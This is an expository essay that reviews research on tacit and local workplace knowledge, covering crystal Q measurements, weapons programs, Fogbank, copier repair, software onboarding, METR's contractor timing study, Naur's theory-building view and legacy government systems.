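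In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high *Q* on either visit, but the Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian results were right because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. Checkhov left them a crystal that he believed was very good, and they spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of hanging it without getting a *Q* above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had told them, but they still trusted him. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured a *Q* of more than 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

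Much of what the Glasgow group had learned would fit on a page. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads, so the thread was less likely to vibrate with the crystal. For trial runs he pumped out the chamber for about half as long as the Glasgow group did, which let him do more of them. He used fine Chinese silk instead of the piano wire they had used. He also greased the thread, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted this method and found that only some people had the right kind of skin. Their notebooks record switching from one colleague's grease to another's.

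Braginsky and two colleagues had already published a book that included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread and mentioned pork fat. But as Collins observes, a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic. Readers had no way to tell that the length of the thread in the drawing was meant literally.

Other things were harder to write down. Nobody had a measure for the right amount of grease, and an experienced member of the group judged it by the look of the band the thread left on the crystal. The group's leader said the most valuable lesson was patience. Before the visits, the group would run the experiment for a morning, get the same value several times and accept it. Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed a value like that.

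Collins thought that papers could convey some of this patience if scientists reported how hard a result had been to get. He gave the example of a note that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven runs. Readers of such a note would know not to give up after a morning, though they would not learn how to grease a thread.

Most of what passed between the groups was what Collins's later book calls relational knowledge, along with some things that people had to show rather than describe. Collins also looked for something close to collective knowledge, which the strong claim depends on, but found that none seemed to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared a broad language of science. So one of the best-documented cases of learning by personal contact gives the strong claim very little support. It also doesn't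 show that contact was necessary, because in July 1999 an Australian group reported replicating the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

### When people had the design

Nuclear weapons programs provide cases in which documents were written to help the reader succeed, unlike those the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists used. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a 1995 study of these programs by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff, on unclassified matters only, and compared the histories of the national programs.

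In 1945, the Soviet Union received a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it at Los Alamos. The Soviet team decided to copy the American design because this seemed safer than relying on their own. When their scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, an official asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The team first tested its bomb in 1949. Copying the bomb had taken slightly longer than inventing it, and Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

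The British also tried to copy the bomb. Unlike the Soviets, they had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom wrote a manual from memory. The British still took five years, though they should have been faster than the Soviets if personal experience was what the Soviets were missing.

MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a shortage of resources and to obstruction by other parts of the British state. They may well be right, which makes the number of years a bad measure of how much knowledge was missing. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of what the copiers had to work out may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering that wasn't in the documents they had, rather than tacit knowledge.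 The other countries' first tests also all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi treat as evidence against a strong version of their own view.

An American experiment, considered alongside the Soviet and British cases, suggests that documents were enough to design a nuclear weapon but not to build one. According to the magazine Nautilus, the Livermore weapons laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them access only to unclassified information, and asked them for a credible design. They produced one, but they did not have to build it, and most of the Soviet and British difficulties arose in turning a design into a weapon.

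The interviews describe work closer to office work, since weapons designers spend much of their time at computers. By the 1980s they had programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion. The designers said that these programs left out important physics and that a prediction within 25 percent of the measured result was pretty good. They used their judgment to decide when to trust a program's results. They thought a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working alongside senior colleagues. One tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because, he said, the subject was "too dynamic."

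Many of these people had a reason to stress their own judgment, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the claim that designers can learn only through tests is an argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, whom one might expect to put more faith in programs. This makes the testimony more credible, but it still comes from inside the laboratories, and nobody compared a designer trained by colleagues with one trained from an excellent textbook.

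The United States later had trouble remaking Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the agency responsible for the warheads had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The refurbishment ran at least a year late and $69 million over budget.

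Retirements explain only part of the difficulty in remaking Fogbank. According to a later account from Los Alamos, engineers reconstructed the old process but found that the new material didn't perform properly. They eventually discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed from one of the ingredients. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had apparently not known about the impurity. Better records would have saved time, but neither they nor interviews with every retired worker would have revealed it. The engineers identified it through chemical analysis and could then document it.

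### Repairs and company procedures

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied a much more common job in an ordinary business, repairing photocopiers, in *Talking about Machines* (1996). He accompanied technicians on service calls and sat with them at lunch. To diagnose a fault, technicians followed company manuals that specified a test, then another depending on the result, usually with no explanation. This worked for faults that the designers had foreseen.

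For other faults, technicians told one another about machines that had shown a strange set of symptoms, what they had tried and what the trouble turned out to be. When two technicians faced a machine that the manual couldn't help with, they traded these stories until they had a possible cause. The stories spread knowledge of unusual faults through the group and included details a manual would omit, such as how a certain customer treated the machine.

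Xerox's later experience suggests that repair knowledge can be written down, although Orr's study is sometimes taken as proof that it can't. The company set up a database called Eureka, where technicians wrote tips that other technicians checked before release. A tip such as "this error code can also mean a fault in that part" fits easily in a database. The manuals had lacked such tips because they were written before the faults had happened, and because the company had a different idea of what a technician needed. However, a database may not make a technician better at picking the relevant story out of hundreds.

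While Orr closely observed one occupation, Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. He wanted to know why a practice that works well in one part of a company often fails to spread to others. He analyzed 271 questionnaires about 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices. To avoid relying on one side's account, he sent questionnaires for each transfer to the unit that already used the practice, the unit that was supposed to adopt it and a third party.

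Szulanski measured nine possible barriers and five aspects of how difficult the transfer had been. He then used canonical correlation, which combines each set of measures into a weighted sum and picks the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87. A barrier with a larger weight contributed more to the combined score.

| Possible barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
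| The recipients lack the background to value and apply the practice | 0.53 |
| People don't fully understand why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipients lack motivation | 0.18 |
| The company does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| The practice lacks a proven record | 0.09 |
| The recipients don't see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
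| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipients are poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

Szulanski concluded that ignorance mattered more than unwillingness, although managers tended to blame jealousy, turf and a dislike of other people's ideas. When he repeated the analysis with more of the questionnaires, the top three barriers stayed in the same order but the smaller weights changed, so little can be concluded from the difference between 0.05 and 0.10.

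Szulanski's choice of companies makes the low weights for motivation less surprising. He picked firms that had strong incentives to spread good practice and were already trying to do it, and the survey mostly missed abandoned transfers. If nearly everyone in a sample is willing, differences in willingness can't explain much. Results might be quite different at a company where staff don't want to share. Szulanski also asked firms to prefer transfers that had shown signs of difficulty, so the survey doesn't measure how often transfers are difficult.

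The practices he studied included software development procedures, drawing standards and a method of accounting for costs, so his findings show that people can have trouble passing on office work too. The largest barrier was gaps in what the recipients already knew, rather than a failure to write the practice down. A unit with the right background may be able to use a thin document, but even a thorough one may not help a unit that lacks that background.

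In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, a study of cross-border transfers also based on 122 cases, Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice to its new setting made the transfer harder, the opposite of what they had expected. This may be because people who change a practice before they understand it can remove something it depends on, as happened when an ingredient of Fogbank was cleaned.

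### What carries over to office work

In each of these cases, certain readers could not do something with the documents they had at the time, but that does not show that no document could have been enough. Several of the gaps have obvious fixes. The laser builders could have published what they were withholding, a caption could have said that the short thread was drawn to scale, and anyone who makes Fogbank now can specify the impurity. Collins himself describes how a difficult experiment becomes routine as scientists explain more of it or engineers build it into a machine. By the time of his laser study, manufacturers were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. Pinch (2013), another sociologist of science, has questioned some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

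However, all of these repairs are obvious only in hindsight. A new experiment has unlimited details that might matter, and an author has to choose among them before knowing where readers will go wrong. The Canadian physicists could not have warned anyone about features they didn't know were important. So even if an adequate document always exists in principle, its authors may be unable to write it until somebody has failed with an earlier version. This is a reason for companies to correct documents after each failure rather than expect a single round of interviews to capture everything.

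Some of the findings apply only to physical work, since software and administration have no equivalent of judging a band of grease by eye or machining an electrode. Programs can also be copied character for character, unlike lasers, which always differ slightly even when built to the same plan. But the surroundings may still differ. The clerk's data export before lunch would fail at a branch office whose server restarts at noon, even if the branch had perfect copies of the program and her instructions.

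The findings about attention carry over much better. Experts leave out what they take for granted, and readers can't tell which details to take literally, whether the subject is a crystal or a month-end reconciliation. Knowing how hard a task is would be just as useful in an office as in a laboratory. If the accounts never balance before the fourth attempt, a newcomer who balances them on the first should probably suspect a mistake. Collins's point about people who had the particulars but had never built a laser may also apply, since companies often ask people to document jobs they have never done. But that finding rests on only two reported failures, so it is a reason for caution rather than an established result.

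Office work may be harder than any of the laboratory work in one respect, because a mistake can go unnoticed. When a laser fails to light, its builder knows that something is missing, and the Glasgow group could hang the same crystal another way the next morning. Someone who deletes a scheduled job that the accounts team needs sees a successful cleanup and has no reason to try again.

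## What newcomers must learn, and how long it takes

A skilled new hire brings her general skills on the first day but still has to learn how the company works. Onboarding is the period in which she learns enough of this local knowledge to work unaided. Comparing her with her colleagues during this period gives a rough estimate of the knowledge's value, since they have similar training and differ mainly in what they know about the company. The estimate is rough because a new graduate is still learning her profession, and an experienced hire may be better or worse at the job than her colleagues.

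### New software developers

Sim and Holt, in *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998), compared joining a software team to taking a job in a new country, which means learning the work, the local customs and sometimes a language. They interviewed four of these "software immigrants" at a large company and found seven patterns in how the newcomers settled in. Four interviews can suggest patterns to look for, but are too few to show how common those patterns are.

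In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon spent 85 hours observing eight recent graduates in their first six months as developers at Microsoft. The graduates could program, write design specifications and persist with a hard problem. They got stuck on technical matters, but also on communicating, working with others and orienting themselves.

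*The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), a post on Greg Wilson's blog Third Bit, gives a more detailed list in its notes on a talk by Begel. New developers were good at programming and design, and used many strategies when debugging. They were bad at navigating a large, old codebase with no written documentation, reproducing bugs, using unfamiliar tools and recognizing when they were stuck. They were also naive about asking questions.

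Those last two problems make each other worse. A newcomer who doesn't realize she is stuck has no reason to ask for help, and one who does still has to work out who would know and whether the question is worth interrupting them for. Begel and Simon had their subjects keep video diaries, with prompts such as how they knew they were stuck and what they did about it. According to a chapter on the study in O'Reilly's *Making Software*, new employees feel that they have to prove to their managers that they are smart, productive and infallible, which may also discourage them from asking questions.

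Begel and Simon traced many of the graduates' problems to poor communication skills and social naivety. That makes their study a poor measure of local knowledge, because someone who learns to ask good questions at Microsoft can use that skill at her next employer. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, tried to exclude the effects of a first job by studying 18 newcomers on 18 projects at IBM. They still found that people settled in more easily when someone confirmed that they were making progress, so graduates are probably not the only newcomers who have trouble judging their own progress. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, studied eight product groups at Microsoft and found that experienced hires also had to learn local processes and tools.

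These studies provide little evidence about how long the learning takes. Zhou and Mockus measured that in 2010 by counting the tasks that developers completed each month. In three small and medium projects, the number rose for a few months after a developer joined and then leveled off. In a large project, it took up to 12 months to level off. But when Zhou and Mockus adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, productivity was still rising at the end of the three years they measured. Over those years, the tasks also became steadily more important to customers, the team, the system as a whole and its future.

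So a manager who counts tasks may consider a newcomer fully trained when the newcomer still has two years of improvement ahead. Part of that improvement is general skill rather than local knowledge, since a developer would get better at programming over three years anywhere. Managers also tend to keep important tasks for people they trust, and earning that trust takes time even when a newcomer knows enough to do the work.

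The length of onboarding also depends partly on what managers do. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) drew on interviews with 32 developers who had recently joined a team and 15 managers, followed by surveys of 189 developers and 37 managers. It found that the tasks newcomers receive affect how they learn, how well they get to know colleagues and how confident they become. The same job, with the same amount to learn, might therefore take two months to learn under one manager and four under another.

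### Experienced people in a new workplace

The best way to separate local knowledge from general skill is to watch the same person do the same work in two places at about the same time. Some heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used patient deaths to measure how well such surgeons performed.

Huckman and Pisano found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations she had recently done there, but not with the number she had done elsewhere. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the surgeons benefited from familiarity with a particular hospital's assets.

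This is strong evidence that experience doesn't transfer completely, though "not significantly" could still mean a benefit too small for the data to show. Another possible explanation is that doctors refer more patients to surgeons who already do well at a hospital, so that good results lead to more operations there as well as the reverse. Surgeons also work with their hands and alongside other people, so some of what they learn about a hospital may not apply to work done through files and messages.

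Security analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares, are closer to ordinary office workers. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda followed star analysts who changed employers in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008). An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda (2004) describes the data as a panel of investment bank analysts from 1988 to 1996. On average, the stars' performance dropped as soon as they moved and stayed lower for at least five years.

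Much of the five-year decline in analysts' performance after they changed firms may come from losing good support rather than from not knowing the new firm. Analysts who moved to less capable firms did worst, while those who moved to better firms showed no significant decline, even though they too had left their old firm's local knowledge behind. Moves between firms of equal capability are probably the fairest test of how long it takes to replace local knowledge, and after those moves the decline lasted two years.

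Analysts who brought teammates with them also showed no significant decline. This may be because they kept what they knew about one another, such as who was good at what and whose numbers needed checking. If so, much of the useful knowledge belonged to a small team rather than to the bank. Another possible explanation is that a bank willing to hire a whole team treated it better.

Employers also lose when a worker leaves. In a frictionless market, a firm that lost a worker would hire an equally good one at the going wage, and nothing would change for the people who stayed. Ordinary departures are a bad test of this because people often leave when a firm is in trouble, so *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) used German administrative records to study what happened after 34,000 workers died unexpectedly.

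After a worker died, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. The raises went to people in the same occupation as the worker who died, which suggests that firms valued an existing employee over an outsider with the same training. When a highly skilled or specialized worker died, wages fell for coworkers in other occupations, perhaps because their work was worth less without her. In a later version of the study, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) estimated that replacing a worker costs a firm a great deal.

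Local knowledge is only part of that cost, because a firm also has to advertise, interview and wait. Jäger and Heining found higher replacement costs for specialized skills and where the labor market was thin, which suggests that a shortage of general skill also contributes. A sudden death is also the worst case for local knowledge, because the worker has no chance to hand anything over or answer questions, as someone who gives a month's notice can.

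### METR's contractors and maintainers

The most direct comparison of people with and without local knowledge comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rates tasks by how long they take people, and it examines how much those times depend on who does the work. The paper uses "context" to mean, essentially, local knowledge that the task description leaves out. A maintainer fixing a bug, for instance, may remember similar bugs, know where to look in the code, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

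The study used five recent issues, or written requests for a fix or change, from one of METR's own code repositories. These were real work that staff needed done. One issue contained two separate jobs, so it was split, making six in total. The study recorded how long the maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took to resolve each job. Outside contractors also attempted the issues. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would grade a colleague's work: 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite.

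Contractor times exist for only four of the six jobs.

| Job | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 | 1 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 | 0.25 |
| One half of the issue that METR split | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 | 1 (on a slight variant) |
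| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

This is the source of the widely repeated finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The finding rests on only four jobs, three of which took a maintainer five minutes. The bottom of the range is too low because it comes from a contractor who spent 113 minutes on work the maintainers could not accept. On the three jobs where the work was acceptable, contractors took about 14 to 19 times as long.

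The comments show the gap most clearly. Writing a simple comment takes no great skill, but the contractor first had to find out what the code was for, which a maintainer already knew. The statistical job shows a different gap. The issue consisted of a title and one sentence about a procedure that did not reweight runs, which was probably enough for a colleague who had worked on the analysis.

Local knowledge may still explain less of the gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers than it seems to. The contractors were skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended highly ranked universities. But METR had chosen its maintainers by a different process, for this kind of work, and they may have been faster programmers or better statisticians. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools and techniques in the code,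 asking questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking versions of data) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling data). Both are used outside METR, so a contractor who had already worked with them would presumably have finished sooner without learning anything about the organization.

The choice of issues may also matter, because in ordinary work people often pick ones they already know how to fix. A maintainer who had written the relevant code a month earlier would be unusually quick. A fairer test would give the same issues to new METR employees, chosen in the same way as the maintainers, and time them again after six months. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

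The gap in speed was much smaller for reviewing solutions than for writing them. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, and contractors took 8. But the maintainers' scores were far more consistent, with correlations of 88 to 91 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent for the contractors. This consistency looks like the shared sense of what is acceptable described by defenders of the strong claim, although people who understand the statistics better would also agree more often.

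The gap between contractors and maintainers may be a fixed delay rather than a ratio. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on every job, including the one that took a maintainer four times as long as the others. These times fit a fixed delay of about 80 minutes for getting oriented at least as well as they fit a multiplier. The two explanations predict very different times for longer jobs, but the job that would have best distinguished them, which took a maintainer nearly four hours, has no contractor time.

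Kwa and colleagues have a little more evidence on this from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects. Each problem has an estimate of how long it would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours. Being new to the code therefore added a lot of time on the short problems but no noticeable time on the long ones. This favors the idea that newcomers lose a fixed amount of time, though the evidence covers only six problems and compares the contractors' times with estimates rather than with anyone's actual times.

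### When a month of onboarding pays

Suppose a job takes a maintainer one hour and a newcomer *t* hours, and that a month of onboarding would make the newcomer as fast as the maintainer. Each later job then saves *t* − 1 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so the month pays for itself after *N* jobs, where

*N* = 167 / (*t* − 1).

The calculation needs four assumptions, none of which METR tested:

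- The gap on jobs of five to twenty minutes tells us the gap on a job of one hour.
- The newcomer produces nothing during the month, and her colleagues' help costs nothing.
- One month closes the whole gap.
- Without onboarding, she would never get any faster.

| How the gap grows with the job | Newcomer's time for a one-hour job | Jobs needed to recover the month |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as long | 5 hours | 42 |
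| Eighteen times as long | 18 hours | 10 |
| A fixed 80 minutes extra | 2 hours 20 minutes | about 125 |

Even 125 one-hour jobs is only about three weeks of full-time work. On these assumptions, a company that expects to keep someone for a year should onboard them whichever reading is right, and one that wants a single afternoon's work should not. The choice of reading matters for cases in between, such as a contractor who will do 50 jobs. If newcomers take five times as long, the time saved over those jobs just makes up for the month of onboarding. If they take a fixed 80 minutes extra per job, it makes up for only about 67 of the month's 167 hours.

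The figure rises from 42 jobs to 53 if a colleague spends a quarter of her month helping. It rises to 84 if a month closes only half the gap, and even half may be generous for a large project, given what Zhou and Mockus found. But most newcomers do some useful work while they learn, which lowers the figure.

The last assumption is the least realistic for a person. Someone who has spent 80 minutes finding her way around a repository will not need another 80 minutes for her second job there, and most onboarding consists of doing real jobs slowly. If she needed that time only once, a separate month of training would never be worthwhile for work like this. The assumption fits an AI agent much better, because an agent starts every job with no memory of the last one unless somebody gives it notes or some other form of memory. An agent without either would need the 80 minutes, or the equivalent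 at its much faster reading speed, for every job.

The calculation also counts only hours, as though a newcomer's work were slower but just as good. That was roughly true of three of METR's four jobs, and maintainers checked all of them. It would not have been true of the billing cleanup, where a newcomer who deleted the job would have taken the same time as a colleague who knew to leave it alone.

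## Old software whose reasons nobody recorded

Most newcomers can ask someone who already knows the job. But the people who built a legacy system (old software that is still in use) have often left, so a newcomer has only the program and whatever notes survive. For example, nobody on the team can say whether it is safe to remove the line of code that rounds prices for a client's old accounting software, even though anyone can see what the line does.

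### Naur's theory of programs

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up while they work, which he called a theory. He treated documentation as secondary and thought that the program and its notes could never replace this understanding.

Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why that part is the way it is. She can also see where a requested change belongs.

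His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group received the full program text with annotations, a lot of written design discussion and personal advice from the first group. But in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The first group spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

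Naur's argument from such cases has four steps:

1. Software has to change, because the activity it supports keeps changing.
2. To change a program well, someone has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already handles.
3. Nobody can reduce that resemblance to rules, any more than they can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine.
4. Newcomers therefore can't get this ability from documents alone. They have to work closely with people who have it.

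Naur concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone requests a change that nobody can handle intelligently. He held that reviving a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible." He advised companies to discard the text of a dead program and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

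The weakest step in the argument is from saying that knowledge can't be stated as rules to saying that it can't be documented. People can't state the rules they use to recognize a face, but they can learn to recognize a stranger from photographs. A document can likewise teach by example what it can't state as rules. A record of twenty past changes, with the reason for putting each one where it went, might have helped the second group more than a description of the compiler's structure did. Naur's two cases don't settle the question, because they come from his own experience and that of people he knew, with no comparison group. In his other case, a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, the expert fault-finders relied on the annotated program text as well as on memory.

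Naur's "strictly impossible" is also weaker than it sounds. He conceded that a new team would nearly always have some knowledge of the old theory, and that revival might produce a different theory from the original. A different theory is usually good enough for a company, as long as its staff can use it to change the program safely.

Rewriting old business software from scratch is risky because a new team can't solve the original problem again unless someone can explain what it was. After forty years of changes, the code may be the most complete record of that problem.

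Ryle's definition of a theory depends on what someone can do, and nothing in it obviously excludes a machine, although Naur believed that a program's theory is inseparable from human beings. If an AI agent could explain each part of a program, justify it and extend the program in keeping with its design, it would have the theory by Ryle's definition. A good experiment would be to give an agent the documents that the second group had for the compiler extension and see whether it uses the existing facilities.

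### What developers ask one another

Naur's account predicts that programmers will depend heavily on one another even when they have all the code. Two studies at Microsoft support this. For *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed developers twice and interviewed eleven. In one survey, 66 percent said that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem, the highest figure for any of the 19 problems listed. More than half had serious trouble understanding code somebody else had written, compared with 17 percent for code they had written themselves a while ago.

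Developers who wanted to understand a piece of code usually read it first, then ran it in a debugger or looked through its history. If that failed, they asked a colleague in person. They tended to skip the design documents, which were hard to find and might be out of date. Almost every team had what LaToza and colleagues call a "team historian," often the lead developer, who answered questions about the code.

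Developers rarely wrote down the answers they found, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Even adding a comment to the code could require a review and a new round of tests. Some developers also felt that what they had learned wasn't authoritative enough to record, or worried that if they signed the comment, others would treat them as the expert.

LaToza and colleagues could not reconcile two findings about design documents. Interviewees said that teams almost never updated them, but survey respondents said that their teams kept 51 percent of them up to date. The survey had 187 questions and fewer than a fifth of the people invited completed it, so the developers who did may have been unusually diligent about paperwork.

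Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched 17 developers at work for about 90 minutes each and noted what they were trying to find out. The developers usually learned what their coworkers were doing easily. They more often had to put off finding out why somebody had written code a certain way, what the program was supposed to do, or what had caused it to reach a particular state. All but two postponed decisions because they didn't know enough about the design.

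Reading the code may not reveal what its designer intended. In one recurring problem, a developer finds a variable with an odd value and has to decide whether the designer foresaw that value and chose to ignore it, or missed it. The code can be identical in both cases. One participant complained about long design meetings that ended in agreement, saying "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that." Two developers had useful design documents, a prototype and a grammar, but still went to colleagues when they doubted the documents' accuracy.

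Neither study shows that people couldn't have written their reasons down, since asking a colleague may have been easier. Ko and colleagues suggest recording design knowledge when somebody asks for it, rather than recording everything in advance. That seems sensible for a team whose members are all still there. But the people maintaining a system in thirty years will have questions that nobody has asked yet, and the colleagues who could have answered them will have left.

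### How much leaves with the people

Programmers call the number of people a project can't afford to lose its truck factor, after the idea of a truck hitting them. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They gave each developer a score for each file:

*score* = 3.293 + 1.098*c* + 0.164*d* − 0.321 ln(1 + *o*)

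Here *c* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *d* is the number of changes she has made to it, and *o* is the number of changes other people have made. She counts as an author if her score reaches a set minimum and is more than three quarters of the file's highest score. With these weights, someone who creates a file and never changes it again stops being an author once another developer has changed it about ten times.

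The method then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who is an author of the most files, until the remaining authors cover less than half the files. The number removed is the truck factor. It was one for 45 of the projects and two for another 42, so about 65 percent of the projects depended on one or two people. Linux had a truck factor of 57, even with its many device drivers excluded.

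When Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether losing those people would cause trouble, the answers were much less alarming. Of the 62 projects with usable answers, 24 had developers who agreed, six had developers who partly agreed, and 27 had developers who disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. One developer pointed out that even the original author has to approach old enough code "with essentially fresh eyes."

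A few of the projects had already lost their only main author. One, a program for browsing GitHub, became almost inactive, and a developer blamed this on having only three people, none of them full time. In another, problems went unresolved for a long time before somebody offered to take over. A third, homebrew-cask, was doing fine, and a developer credited comprehensive documentation and colleagues who were ready to explain the rules to newcomers. Developers in the survey also named documentation more often than any other remedy.

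The colleagues who took over homebrew-cask had probably already worked with its main author, so some of them may have had the theory before he left. The project is therefore not a clear counterexample to Naur. Still, the cases show that a project can survive without the person who wrote most of its files, and that its survival depends on whether anyone has time for it as well as on what they know.

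In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tried to measure the knowledge lost over time as developers left Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. They counted a file as abandoned when people who had left were the last to change at least 90 percent of its lines. They also used a measure from finance called expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of periods. The Avaya project averaged 209 newly abandoned files per quarter, and its expected shortfall was 797, 3.8 times as many.

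That ratio is uncertain because the Avaya data covered only eight quarters. The worst 5 percent is less than half of one quarter, so it had to be estimated from a curve fitted to the data. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including the one behind Chrome, and found that the expected shortfall ranged from 1.9 to 11.4 times the average. Large losses do seem to happen occasionally, but the multiple varies too much to plan around.

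Nassif and Robillard also found that in seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. A working file can sit untouched without causing problems until someone needs to change it, so this may be less worrying than it sounds. The measure is also based only on who typed each line, so it misses colleagues who reviewed the file and understand it well.

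Experienced colleagues make up for much of the knowledge lost when developers leave. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, a review of the original study, Wilson (2021) quotes the study's finding that 81 percent of the developers who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience, compared with 54 percent for Chrome. Real losses were also usually smaller than in simulations where people left at random, possibly because the most committed developers were less likely to leave. Retirement removes this protection because the people who leave are those who have been there longest.

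### Government systems

Governments run some of the oldest software still in daily use. For *Information Technology* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 federal agencies to each name the three old systems they most needed to replace or upgrade. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, including age, operating cost, security risk and whether the vendor still supported them. The 11 with the highest scores were 23 to 60 years old.

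| Agency | Age in years | Outdated language? | Planned completion, as of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Treasury | 51 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | December 2028 |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | 2031 |
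| Transportation | 31 | Yes | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Dates for part of the work |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No plan |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | August 2027 |

Both Treasury systems use COBOL, a business programming language from the late 1950s, and assembly language, which is close to a machine's instructions. GAO notes that fewer and fewer people can work with either. In *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), a GAO interview about the findings, GAO's Kevin Walsh said old systems cost more to maintain partly because the staff who know how to maintain them have often retired or left.

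A shortage of COBOL programmers is different from a shortage of people who know why the software works as it does. COBOL is a general professional skill, which an agency can hire for, teach or, by now, get from an AI model. But a new COBOL programmer won't have the local knowledge of a retired employee who knew why the tax system treats one group of filers differently. The audit covers languages, hardware and security in much more depth than lost reasons, so it doesn't establish how much of the trouble comes from each shortage.

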